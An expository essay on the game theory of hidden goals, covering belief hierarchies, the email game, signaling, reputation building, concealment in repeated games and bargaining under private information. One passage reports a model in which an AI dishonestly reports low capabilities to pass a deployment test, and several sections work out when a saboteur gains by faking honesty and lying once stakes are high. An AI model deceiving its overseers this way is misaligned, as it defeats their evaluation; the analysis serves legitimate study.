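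So Harsanyi's notion of a type is general enough. But this result doesn't provide a common prior, since the space also contains belief hierarchies that no common prior could produce. It also doesn't help modellers choose a list. The complete space is far too large to calculate with, so they still work with small pieces of it. Leaving out the higher levels would be harmless if those levels hardly affected behaviour.

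### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that they can affect it a great deal. His two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. The same game can take place in the software project. Two maintainers, Ana and Ben, must each decide whether to accuse the newcomer or carry on as usual. Here are their payoffs, with Ana's first:

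| | Newcomer is a builder | Newcomer is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| **Both carry on** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Both accuse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Only Ana accuses** | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| **Only Ben accuses** | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |

Both players want to accuse a saboteur together, but neither wants to accuse alone. The numbers 2 and 4 are only examples, and the result holds whenever the penalty for accusing alone is larger than the reward for correctly accusing together.

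Ana learns whether the newcomer is a builder or a saboteur. If the newcomer is a saboteur, her computer automatically emails Ben. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of not arriving, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one fails. Each maintainer sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. The newcomer is a builder with probability 0.51 and a saboteur with probability 0.49, matching the probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

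Suppose Ana carries on when she learns that the newcomer is a builder, which is never worse for her than accusing. Ben receives nothing if the newcomer is a builder, which has probability 0.51, or if it is a saboteur and Ana's email fails, which has probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. So when he receives nothing, he is about 99% sure that the newcomer is a builder, and he carries on.

Next, suppose Ana knows that the newcomer is a saboteur, has sent one email and has heard nothing back. Either her email failed (probability 0.01), or it arrived and Ben's reply failed (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Ben has received nothing and will carry on. Her expected payoff from accusing is therefore at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1. Carrying on gives her 0, so she carries on even though she knows the newcomer is a saboteur.

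Ben can reason the same way. If he has sent one reply and heard nothing more, his reply is slightly more likely to have failed than Ana's next message. If his reply failed, Ana is in the position just described and will carry on, so he should too. The argument repeats for any number of confirmations. Even after twenty, they carry on and get 0, although both know the saboteur's goal, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. If the goal were common knowledge, accusing together would be an equilibrium worth 2 to each of them.

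Two real maintainers with twenty confirmations would presumably accuse the saboteur, so the game is a poor predictor of what people do. The result also depends on the size of the penalty. If a lone accuser lost only 1, Ana could expect 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 1, or about 0.49, from accusing after a single email, provided Ben accuses once he gets it, so they could coordinate almost immediately. But the original payoffs show that a model in which a goal is common knowledge can give a very different answer from one in which it is almost common knowledge.

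### How much small doubts matter

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that this kind of sensitivity is general. The result is about rationalizable actions, which are those a rational player could choose while believing that the others are rational, that they believe everyone else is rational, and so on. When everyone knows that the newcomer is a saboteur, both of Ana's actions are rationalizable, because each is best if she expects Ben to do the same.

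Weinstein and Yildiz proved that for any type and any of its rationalizable actions, a slight change to the type's beliefs can make that action the only rationalizable one. A change counts as slight if the lower levels of the belief hierarchy stay almost the same, even if high levels change a lot. The email game is one such change, and it leaves carrying on as the only rationalizable action. A different change, which could start from a remote suspicion that one of the maintainers enjoys accusing people, would leave accusing as the only rationalizable action.

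Game theorists often handle games with several equilibria by adding criteria, called refinements, to select one. Weinstein and Yildiz concluded that the only predictions that still hold after small mistakes about players' beliefs are those that are true of every rationalizable strategy, which an analyst could have made without the refinement. Their later paper, *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, extends the result to repeated games. It shows that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

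The theorem assumes that the set of possible payoff functions is rich enough. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, says this essentially means giving up every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, and he objects that such a test is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, if it is common knowledge that Ana and Ben's payoffs are the ones in the table, carrying on is always a best response to carrying on, whatever they believe about the newcomer, so a small doubt cannot make accusing their only choice. A modeller who knows something about the players' goals can therefore rule out some of the changes that Weinstein and Yildiz allow.

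The result for the agent and the newcomer also holds when anyone's beliefs are slightly wrong. Each type of newcomer has only one reasonable action, so at q = 0.6 the agent has only one too. Slight errors matter more in games where a saboteur's best action depends on how the team will interpret it, because these games often have several equilibria.

### Models without a common prior

If strangers' beliefs don't come from a common prior, a model can drop the assumption that they do. This is an old idea. Harsanyi credited Selten with observing that treating each type as a separate player works even when the players' beliefs are inconsistent. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) develops the idea for multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). A MAID is a graph of a game. Its nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs, and its arrows show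 what affects what and what each agent sees before it decides.

An ordinary MAID assumes that every agent knows the diagram is correct. Foxabbott and colleagues instead use a set of subjective models, each consisting of a diagram and every agent's beliefs about which model in the set is the true one. Formally, the game is a tuple (N, S*, S), where N is the set of agents, S is the set of models and S* is the true model. The only consistency requirement on the agents' beliefs is that each agent knows its own.

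In one example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI reports its capabilities and gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the AI's true capabilities and is testing its honesty. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. But the AI is certain that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, sees only its report and wants to deploy a system with low capabilities. It also thinks that all this is common knowledge.

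The AI therefore always reports low capabilities and expects a payoff of 1. But the human deploys it only when the report is true, so its average payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. It would have got 1 by being honest. An analyst who assumed the AI knew the human's goal would have predicted honesty.

No common prior fits this situation. Under a common prior, the probability of a model must equal the average probability that each agent gives it. The AI gives the true model probability zero in every case, so the common prior would have to do the same, ruling out the true model. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that belief systems with a common prior have measure zero among all belief systems, which generalizes the problem of fitting four beliefs with three numbers. This isn't strong evidence about real agents, because nobody picks beliefs at random, and agents with similar training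 or experience may well hold similar ones. In the example, however, the AI's one confident mistake is enough to place the game outside Harsanyi's consistent games.

Without a common prior, no lottery produces the agents' beliefs, so the model doesn't define the probability that an agent comes to hold one set of beliefs instead of another. Nash equilibria still exist when the game is finite and agents remember what they have seen and done, but they can be strange. In the example, the human is certain that the AI's model is wrong. Her strategy must still specify what she would do if it were right. She gives that case no weight, so acting at random in it doesn't lower her expected utility, and there is an equilibrium in which she does. But the AI thinks its model is right and that she is rational, so it has no reason to expect her to act at random. Foxabbott and colleagues say that such equilibria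 violate common knowledge of rationality.

Their remedy is to cut the hierarchy off at a finite depth. The modeller assumes a fixed behaviour at the bottom level. The agent one level up chooses its best response to that behaviour, the next agent responds to that choice, and so on up to the real game. In the example, Foxabbott and colleagues suppose that the AI thinks the human expects an honest report. This imagined human would deploy only a system that reports low capabilities, so the AI always reports low. The real human anticipates this, checks the true capabilities and deploys only when the report is honest.

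This method gives the answer one would expect, but the modeller has to choose how the agent at the bottom level behaves, and that choice can change the result. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects a random report. The imagined human would then ignore the report and rely on the 10% chance of high capabilities. Deploying would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to her, so she would always deploy, and the AI would have no reason to hide anything. The modeller also still needs a list, and it is longer than Harsanyi's because it must include the mistaken models that the agents might believe.

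## Theory: when hiding a goal pays

At a prior of 0.6, the agent in the last example turned away every newcomer, including those it would have liked to work with. It could instead give each newcomer a small job first and watch what happens.

### A trial period

The agent's payoffs stay the same: 3 for partnering with a builder (a newcomer that shares its goal), −5 for partnering with a saboteur, and 1 for working alone. So the agent still wants to be at least 75% sure that a newcomer is a builder before accepting it. A builder always helps with the small job. A saboteur loses 1 by helping, because this advances a project it wants to fail, but gains 4 if the agent later accepts it. The job itself is worth nothing to the agent.

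Suppose the prior is 0.8. If saboteurs help just as builders do, the agent is still 80% sure after the trial that it faces a builder. The agent accepts, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 is more than 1. A saboteur that helps gets 4 − 1 = 3, while one that doesn't help is turned away and gets 0. So every saboteur helps, and the types pool.

At a prior of 0.6, pooling is not an equilibrium. If every saboteur helped, the agent would be only 60% sure that a helper wasn't a saboteur and would refuse it, so a saboteur would lose 1 by helping and gain nothing. Separation isn't an equilibrium either. If no saboteur helped, the agent would accept every helper, and a saboteur could gain 3 by helping.

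The only stable outcome is for saboteurs to help some of the time. Let h be the probability that a saboteur helps. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that a helper is a builder is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4h).

If this were above 0.75, the agent would accept every helper and all saboteurs would help. If it were below 0.75, the agent would accept none and no saboteur would help. So it must equal 0.75, which gives h = 0.5. The agent is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting a helper, and it must accept just often enough to make saboteurs indifferent between helping and not helping. If it accepts with probability r, a saboteur gets 4r − 1 from helping and 0 from not helping, so r = 1/4.

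| Prior | Saboteur helps | Belief after help | Agent accepts a helper | Saboteur's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 time in 7 | 0.75 | 1 time in 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 time in 2 | 0.75 | 1 time in 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Always | 0.8 | Always | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | Always | 0.9 | Always | 3 | 2.2 |

In this game, a saboteur gains by hiding its goal only if the agent was already inclined to trust newcomers. At priors below 0.75, it does no better on average than if it showed its goal. The agent's average payoff is the same with or without the trial at each of these priors. But the trial does help builders at 0.6, because the agent accepts a quarter of them instead of none.

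The agent could do better if it could commit to a rule in advance. Suppose it promises to accept exactly one helper in five. Helping is then worth 4 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.2 to a saboteur, so only builders help, and the agent averages 0.6 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.24. But the rule is hard to keep. Once the agent sees a newcomer help, it knows the newcomer is a builder and will want to accept that newcomer despite its promise.

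### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The strategies and beliefs in each row of the table form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard solution for games of incomplete information played in stages. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one available from every point where that player moves, given its beliefs there, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

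Bayes' rule doesn't apply to moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. At a prior of 0.8, every newcomer helps, so the rule gives 0/0 for a newcomer that doesn't. The equilibrium must still include a belief about such a newcomer, and the agent has to suspect that it is a saboteur. If the agent accepted newcomers that didn't help, a saboteur would skip the job and get 4 instead of 3. The suspicion is reasonable because builders always help.

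Sometimes these beliefs are much less reasonable. In a textbook example, a stranger who may be a friend or an enemy can offer a gift. Either type gains 1 if the recipient accepts the gift and loses 1 if she refuses it, and she wants gifts only from friends. Even if 99% of strangers are friends, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which nobody offers anything, because the recipient would assume that any gift came from an enemy, and with no gifts offered, that assumption is never tested. Game theorists usually dismiss such equilibria as implausible, but they need an extra criterion to do so.

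### Claims and costly signals

Cheap talk doesn't help a builder, since a saboteur would say the same thing, but it can work when different types want different responses. Carl, the researcher who prefers problem C, can tell Ruth so. If he preferred D, he would say D, since he wants her to join him on whichever problem he chooses.

Cheap talk can also be partly informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows how much it can convey when both sides know their conflict of interest and only one side knows the relevant fact. Suppose a tester knows how serious a bug is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The team wants its effort to equal the bug's seriousness, and the tester always wants 0.1 more. If the team believed exact figures, the tester would add 0.1 to each one, so exact figures can't be credible.

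The tester can credibly say only whether the bug's severity is below or above 0.3. The team responds to "below" with the average effort for that range, 0.15, and to "above" with 0.65. A tester who sees a bug of exactly 0.3 would like an effort of 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so testers with less serious bugs prefer to say "below" and those with more serious ones "above". The messages become less informative as the conflict grows, and they carry no information once the tester wants at least 0.25 more effort than the team does.

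Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a costly signal can convey information that talk can't. In his example, an employer can't tell workers who are worth 2 to it from workers who are worth 1. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but each year costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the less productive workers 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y years of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay out of school if 2 − y is less than 1, and the more productive ones attend if 2 − 0.5y is more than 1. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates them. This works because schooling costs the more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, either both types would attend or neither would.

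The trial job meets part of Spence's condition, since helping lowers a saboteur's payoff by 1 and leaves a builder's unchanged. But one job is too little to deter a saboteur, which would give up as much as 4 to be accepted. A trial of five such jobs would separate the types. At a prior of 0.6, the agent would then average 2.2, the same as if goals were visible. To set the length of the trial, the agent has to know how much acceptance is worth to a saboteur. It also has to choose work that a saboteur dislikes because of its goal, so a simple test of skill would not work.

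### Waiting for a bigger prize

A longer trial may fail if the newcomer expects something much more valuable later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied relationships in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The other agent can become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. Sobel also described when that agent benefits from exploiting its reputation.

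A small example shows the timing. Before each of four releases, an adviser tells a software team which of two versions is safe. Each version is equally likely to be the safe one. The team gains the stake if it picks the safe version and loses the stake if it doesn't. The stakes are 1, 1, 10 and 1. With probability 0.6, the adviser is a friend, who wants what the team wants. Otherwise the adviser is an enemy, who wants the opposite. If the team catches the adviser lying, it ignores all later advice and guesses, which gives both sides an average of 0.

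An enemy who lies at the first release gains 1 and nothing more. Telling the truth once and then lying gives −1 + 1 = 0. Telling the truth twice and lying at the third release gives −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, and waiting until the fourth gives −1 − 1 − 10 + 1 = −11. So the enemy gives the team honest advice twice, then lies when 10 is at stake.

Even after working all this out, the team should follow the advice at the third release, because doing so is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, compared with 0 for guessing. But the first two honest reports should not reassure it, because an enemy would have made them too. A low-stakes test exposes an enemy only if the enemy has no better chance to lie later. If the stakes had been 1 at every release, for example, the enemy would have lied immediately.

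Agents can also build reputations for keeping their promises. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents and tells each one what action it intends to take. The player may be honest or opportunistic. An opportunistic player may make some promises more often than an honest one would, so hearing one of these promises can make the opponent more suspicious. A patient player can still gain from a reputation for honesty.

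### Using a goal without revealing it

A single lie can expose Sobel's enemy. Agents can also reveal their goals more gradually by pursuing them. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this in the 1960s, using repeated two-player zero-sum games in which only one player knows the payoffs.

Suppose an attacker wants the data on one of two servers, A or B, and a defender doesn't know which. In every round the attacker raids one server and the defender guards one. The attacker gets 1 if it raids the server it wants and that server is unguarded, and 0 otherwise. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Each then sees which server the other chose, but the defender doesn't find out whether the raid took anything valuable. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives this game's payoff matrices as a basic example of the theory.

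Let p be the defender's probability that the attacker wants A. The attacker could raid A with probability x in every round, whichever server it wants. Its average payoff is px if the defender guards B and (1 − p)(1 − x) if the defender guards A. The defender will guard the server that gives the attacker less, so the attacker does best by making the two payoffs equal. This gives x = 1 − p and a payoff of p(1 − p) per round. When p is 1/2, the attacker gets 1/4.

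An attacker that goes straight for the server it wants does better at first, getting 1/2 on average in the first round with even odds. But the defender then knows the goal and guards that server, so the attacker gets 0 in every later round. Over 100 rounds, the direct attacker gets 0.5, and one that ignores its goal gets 25. An attacker that ignores its goal for 99 rounds and goes for the server it wants in the last one gets 24.75 + 0.5 = 25.25.

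In other games it is better to reveal the goal, or part of it. Aumann and Maschler found a general rule. Let u(p) be the informed player's value per round when it ignores what it knows. In the long run, the most it can guarantee per round is cav u(p), the concavification of u, which is the smallest concave function that is never below u. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u, following the curve where it bulges upwards and crossing any dip in a straight line.

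The straight sections come from partial revelation. The informed player can let its first move depend loosely on what it knows, so that the opponent's belief moves to p₁ with probability λ and to p₂ with probability 1 − λ. It can choose any p₁ and p₂ as long as the new beliefs average out to the old one:

λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ = p.

If it ignores its information from then on, its average payoff is λu(p₁) + (1 − λ)u(p₂), which lies on the line between two points of the curve.

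The informed player can't do better than this for long because the opponent's belief can't keep changing much. A bound in Renault's proof implies that, starting from even odds between two possibilities, the probability the opponent assigns to either one changes by at most 0.05 per round on average over 100 rounds, and by at most 0.005 over 10,000. When the belief hardly changes, the informed player must be nearly ignoring what it knows, so it gets only about u.

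Here are the long-run payoffs in three of Renault's examples, each starting from even odds:

| Game | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two servers | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by revealing nothing |
| A game with u(p) = −p(1 − p) | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing everything |
| A game with three responses for the opponent | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing part |

In the server game, p(1 − p) is concave, so it equals its concave hull and the attacker should conceal its goal completely. In the second game, the curve is convex, so the informed player does worse by concealing what it knows.

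The third game shows why an agent might reveal part of what it knows. The opponent can hold the informed player to 0 if it is certain of the state, or, with a more cautious response, if it thinks both states equally likely. But if the opponent is 75% sure of the state, every response gives the informed player at least 1 on average. When the opponent starts out thinking the states equally likely, the informed player can make it 75% sure by choosing one of two actions at the start and repeating it forever. It chooses the first action with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other, so either action leaves the opponent 75% sure of one of the states.

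The rule partly holds when the players care about something other than their average payoff. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) allow any long-run payoff that no finite number of rounds can change. They find that the informed player can still guarantee the concavification, but give an example in which the game has no value, meaning that the opponent can't hold the informed player to that guarantee.

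Some researchers on artificial agents have also studied the choice between exploiting information now and concealing it to keep an advantage later, including Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*. Because these games are zero-sum, the other player loses whatever the informed player gains from secrecy, whereas in mixed-motive settings secrecy can benefit both sides.

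### When doubt helps both players

When two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times and their goals are common knowledge, reasoning backwards from the last round leads them to defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a slight doubt about one player can overturn this result.

In their game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is negative. Call the players Rosa and Colin. Colin thinks there is a small probability that Rosa can only play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. Otherwise she is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff.

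Suppose Rosa is ordinary, Colin cooperated in the last round, n rounds remain, and the probability that Colin is a tit-for-tat player is q. If Rosa defects, she reveals that she is ordinary. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so she gets at most a in total.

If she cooperates, she gets at least b in this round and keeps Colin's doubt alive. Colin can then do fairly well by cooperating until she defects, because he would earn 1 in nearly every round against a real tit-for-tat player and would lose at most −b against an ordinary one. Rosa can stay within a − b of his total by playing tit-for-tat herself. Working through these bounds, Kreps and colleagues show that she can expect at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a from the later rounds. Cooperating is therefore better for her if

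b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a, or n > (2a − 4b + 2q) / q.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, Rosa cooperates as long as more than 72 rounds remain. Colin's part of the argument adds one round to the bound, if we ignore equilibria that are worse for the players than another equilibrium. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players would therefore cooperate for at least the first 927. The true number may be much higher. If Colin were certain that Rosa played tit-for-tat, the formula would still allow defection in the last ten rounds, although he would defect only in the last one.

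Rosa hides her real goal for most of the game, and Colin is better off because she does. If she announced it and he believed her, they would both get 0.

Rosa and Colin can cooperate even if he isn't fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Colin knows that Rosa is ordinary, but she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. Cooperation can survive several more layers of uncertainty about who knows what, as long as her real type isn't common knowledge. The lack of common knowledge makes cooperation possible here, whereas in the email game it kept two maintainers from coordinating.

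The result depends on what kind of goal Colin thinks Rosa might have. If he suspects only that she enjoys mutual cooperation in each round, and his own selfishness is common knowledge, both players defect throughout. He will certainly defect in the last round, and Rosa gains nothing by cooperating alone, even if she enjoys mutual cooperation, so the backward argument still holds. Kreps and colleagues say that this is true for any doubt confined to one player's payoffs within each round. A tit-for-tat player is different because it cares about how its moves relate to earlier ones. If both players suspect each other of enjoying mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but there is also an equilibrium in which they don't. A modeller therefore has to specify which goals are possible to work out whether hidden goals will help cooperation.

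The same kind of doubt can also hurt people. Suppose a chain store faces a fixed number of potential competitors, one after another, and fighting each one costs the store more than sharing the market. If everyone knows this, the store should never fight, by the same backward argument. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small doubt about the players' payoffs. A store that would rather share can then fight early to look like one that enjoys fighting. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) explains that the early fights may be rational, even though each is costly in isolation, because they deter later competitors.

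### A laboratory test of reputation

Economists have tested some of these predictions with people. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game in which one borrower meets eight lenders, one per period. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who gets one decides whether to repay. Later lenders know what happened in earlier periods. Sequential equilibrium is a slightly stricter version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

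Most borrowers had payoffs that made default the best choice in a single period. The rest had payoffs that made repayment the best choice, and the lenders knew how common these honest borrowers were but not whether they faced one. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reports that three experiments had 10% honest borrowers and three had 33%. The payoffs in the 33% design, in an experimental currency later exchanged for dollars, were:

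| | Lender | Selfish borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 |
| **Loan repaid** | 40 | 60 |
| **Loan not repaid** | −100 | 150 |

The last lender knows that a selfish borrower will default. If P is the probability that the borrower is honest, lending earns her 40P − 100(1 − P) on average. Not lending earns her 10, so she should lend only if P is above 11/14, or about 79%. Only 33% of borrowers are honest, but a selfish borrower can raise her estimate of P by repaying earlier loans.

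Working backwards from the last period, we can predict that a selfish borrower will repay for certain in the first three periods. If she keeps getting loans and hasn't yet defaulted, she should then default with probabilities of about 20%, 35%, 42%, 56% and 100% in periods four to eight. Each repayment in periods four to seven raises the lenders' belief that she is honest, from 33% to 38%, 49%, 62% and 79%. In the last four periods, lenders should lend about 64% of the time to a borrower who has just repaid. This leaves a selfish borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting in the period before.

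After subjects had played the eight-period game many times, selfish borrowers generally repaid in the early periods and defaulted increasingly often towards the end. They repaid later into the game and more often than the equilibrium predicts. Some lenders also made loans to borrowers who had already defaulted, which the equilibrium rules out.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders brought a "homemade" prior to the experiment, a belief that some borrowers with selfish payoffs would behave honestly anyway. They estimated this probability at 17%, which by Schmidt's formula raises the lenders' starting belief in the 33% design to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67, or about 44%, and moves the first expected default from period four to period five. They then ran experiments with no honest borrowers, and a homemade prior of about 17% again fitted best.

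The agreement between designs is striking, but Schmidt points out that each estimate used data from only one period, the first in which borrowers defaulted to a significant extent. When he fitted several versions of the theory to all the periods, some explained the departures from equilibrium well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied between designs.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested the theory more rigorously by changing the payoffs. They first got similar results to Camerer and Weigelt with the same payoffs, then made default less profitable for selfish borrowers. The theory predicts that borrowers will behave as before, even though they gain less by defaulting, and that lenders will lend less often. If a default paid 100 instead of 150, for example, lenders in the later periods should lend about 44% of the time instead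 of 64%.

In the trial period, too, a change in one side's payoffs changes the other side's behaviour, because in equilibrium each side randomises at the rate that keeps the other indifferent. If acceptance were worth 8 to a saboteur instead of 4, a saboteur at a prior of 0.6 would still help half the time, but the agent would accept one helper in eight instead of one in four.

According to Schmidt, both predictions about the new payoffs failed. Ochs and Neral found that subjects responded systematically to the change, but not in the predicted direction, and that homemade priors couldn't explain the difference. Their game had six periods, and the borrower faced the same lender throughout, so it wasn't an exact repeat of the earlier experiment. Still, the results suggest that people understand why they should look honest early and exploit that reputation later, but don't randomise at the rates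 the theory requires.

Schmidt also suggested why lenders might forgive a default. In the standard equilibrium, one default proves that the borrower is selfish. He added a small chance that any player's action goes wrong, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. A borrower with a good reputation can then survive one default, because the lender may think it was an accident. The software team has a similar problem, since even a builder will occasionally break a release. But allowing for mistakes also gives saboteurs an excuse, and if mistakes are too common, reputation loses its value. With the payoffs above, once the chance of random interference exceeds about 29%, a selfish borrower never wants to repay in the seventh period, because the last lender is too likely to refuse her by accident.

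The evidence on the Prisoner's Dilemma is also mixed. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and judged that it predicted behaviour well. In a similar experiment, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) found that the play of only 25% of subjects was consistent with building a reputation. A group's average can therefore follow the predicted pattern even if most of its members aren't concealing their goals in the way the model describes.

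## Theory and tests: what private motives cost in bargaining

In the trial period and the lending game, only one side had a type to hide, but in bargaining both sides usually do. Suppose the software team wants to buy a domain name from its owner. Each side knows that the other wants a good price, but the owner doesn't know the most the team would pay (its value), and the team doesn't know the least she would accept (her cost). Each number is private information about that side's payoff function.

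If both sides knew the owner's cost and the team's value, they could easily find a deal. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, in thousands of dollars, any price in between makes both better off, so they could settle on 0.5. When the numbers are private, the owner has a reason to insist that she needs at least 0.55, and the team has a reason to insist that it can't pay more than 0.45. If neither gives way, they lose a deal worth 0.2.

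Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no bargaining procedure can avoid this.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Call a procedure efficient if the object changes hands whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, and never otherwise. The theorem has four conditions:

- One seller has one object to sell to one buyer, and both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
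- Each knows its own number and treats the other's as an independent random draw. Every number in some interval is possible, and the seller's and buyer's intervals overlap.
- Either side can refuse to take part once it knows its own number, so both must expect to gain at least 0.
- No outsider puts money in.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an efficient Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for every bargaining procedure, from sealed offers to weeks of haggling, using a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a coordinator could instead privately ask both sides for their numbers, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If either side could gain by giving the coordinator a false number, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had that number, so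 the original procedure wouldn't have been in equilibrium. Honest reports are therefore an equilibrium of the coordinator's procedure and lead to the same trades. So if no procedure with honest reports is efficient, no procedure is.

The rest of the argument is about the cost of keeping people honest. Suppose every cost and value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the coordinator arranges every worthwhile trade. A team with a value of 0.6 could report 0.5. It would then get the domain name half the time, on the same terms as a team whose value really was 0.5, and the name would be worth 0.1 more to it. So the lie would give it 0.05 more than an honest team with a value of 0.5 expects. To keep the 0.6 team honest, the procedure must give it at least that much more. The same reasoning applies to every small step from 0 up to the team's value v, so the team's expected gain must be at least

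∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2.

This averages 1/6 over all values of v. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the owner must also expect at least 1/6 on average. But the trades create only 1/6 in total, which can't cover both. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

The theorem requires the intervals to overlap. If everyone knew that the cost was below 0.4 and the value above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work. Both sides would still have private numbers, but these wouldn't affect whether they should trade. The theorem can also fail when only a few numbers are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the cost is 1 or 4 and the value is 0 or 3, with even odds. A fixed price of 2 allows the only worthwhile trade and no others. If every number in between becomes possible, however unlikely, no procedure is perfectly efficient, although the loss may be tiny.

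Relaxing the other conditions can also restore efficiency. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier mechanism that is efficient without a subsidy, but some participants expect to lose from it. A company that owns both agents could order them to use it, but independent participants who expected to lose would refuse. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, and that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

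### Splitting the difference

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure that shows how large the loss can be. The owner and the team each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the team's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade.

Honest prices are not an equilibrium. If the owner asks for slightly more than her cost, she gets a better price in every trade that still happens, and she loses only trades that would have gained her almost nothing. The team has the same reason to offer less than its value. When all costs and values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which an owner with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a team with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. They trade only if

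2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which means v − c ≥ 1/4.

If the owner's cost is 0.4 and the team's value is 0.6, the owner asks for about 0.517, the team offers about 0.483, and they don't trade.

The probability density of a positive gap d between value and cost is 1 − d, so the expected total gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64, or about 0.141.

If every worthwhile trade happened, the integral would start at 0 and equal 1/6, or about 0.167. The split-the-difference rule therefore achieves about 84% of the possible gain. It loses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

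Here is how it compares with some other arrangements:

| Arrangement | When they trade | Chance of trade | Expected total gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers known | Value is above cost | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Split the difference | Value is at least 1/4 above cost | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Owner makes one final offer | Value is above (1 + c)/2 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
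| Broker maximises its own profit | Value is at least 1/2 above cost | 12.5% | 1/12 | 50% |

The broker keeps half of the gain in the last row. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure yields more than the 9/64 in the second row when the four conditions hold and all numbers are equally likely. An analyst who assumed known values would predict 1/6 and have no reason to think that the procedure matters. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) covers other distributions and shows that private information need not eliminate more than half of the possible gain if the median cost is below the median value.

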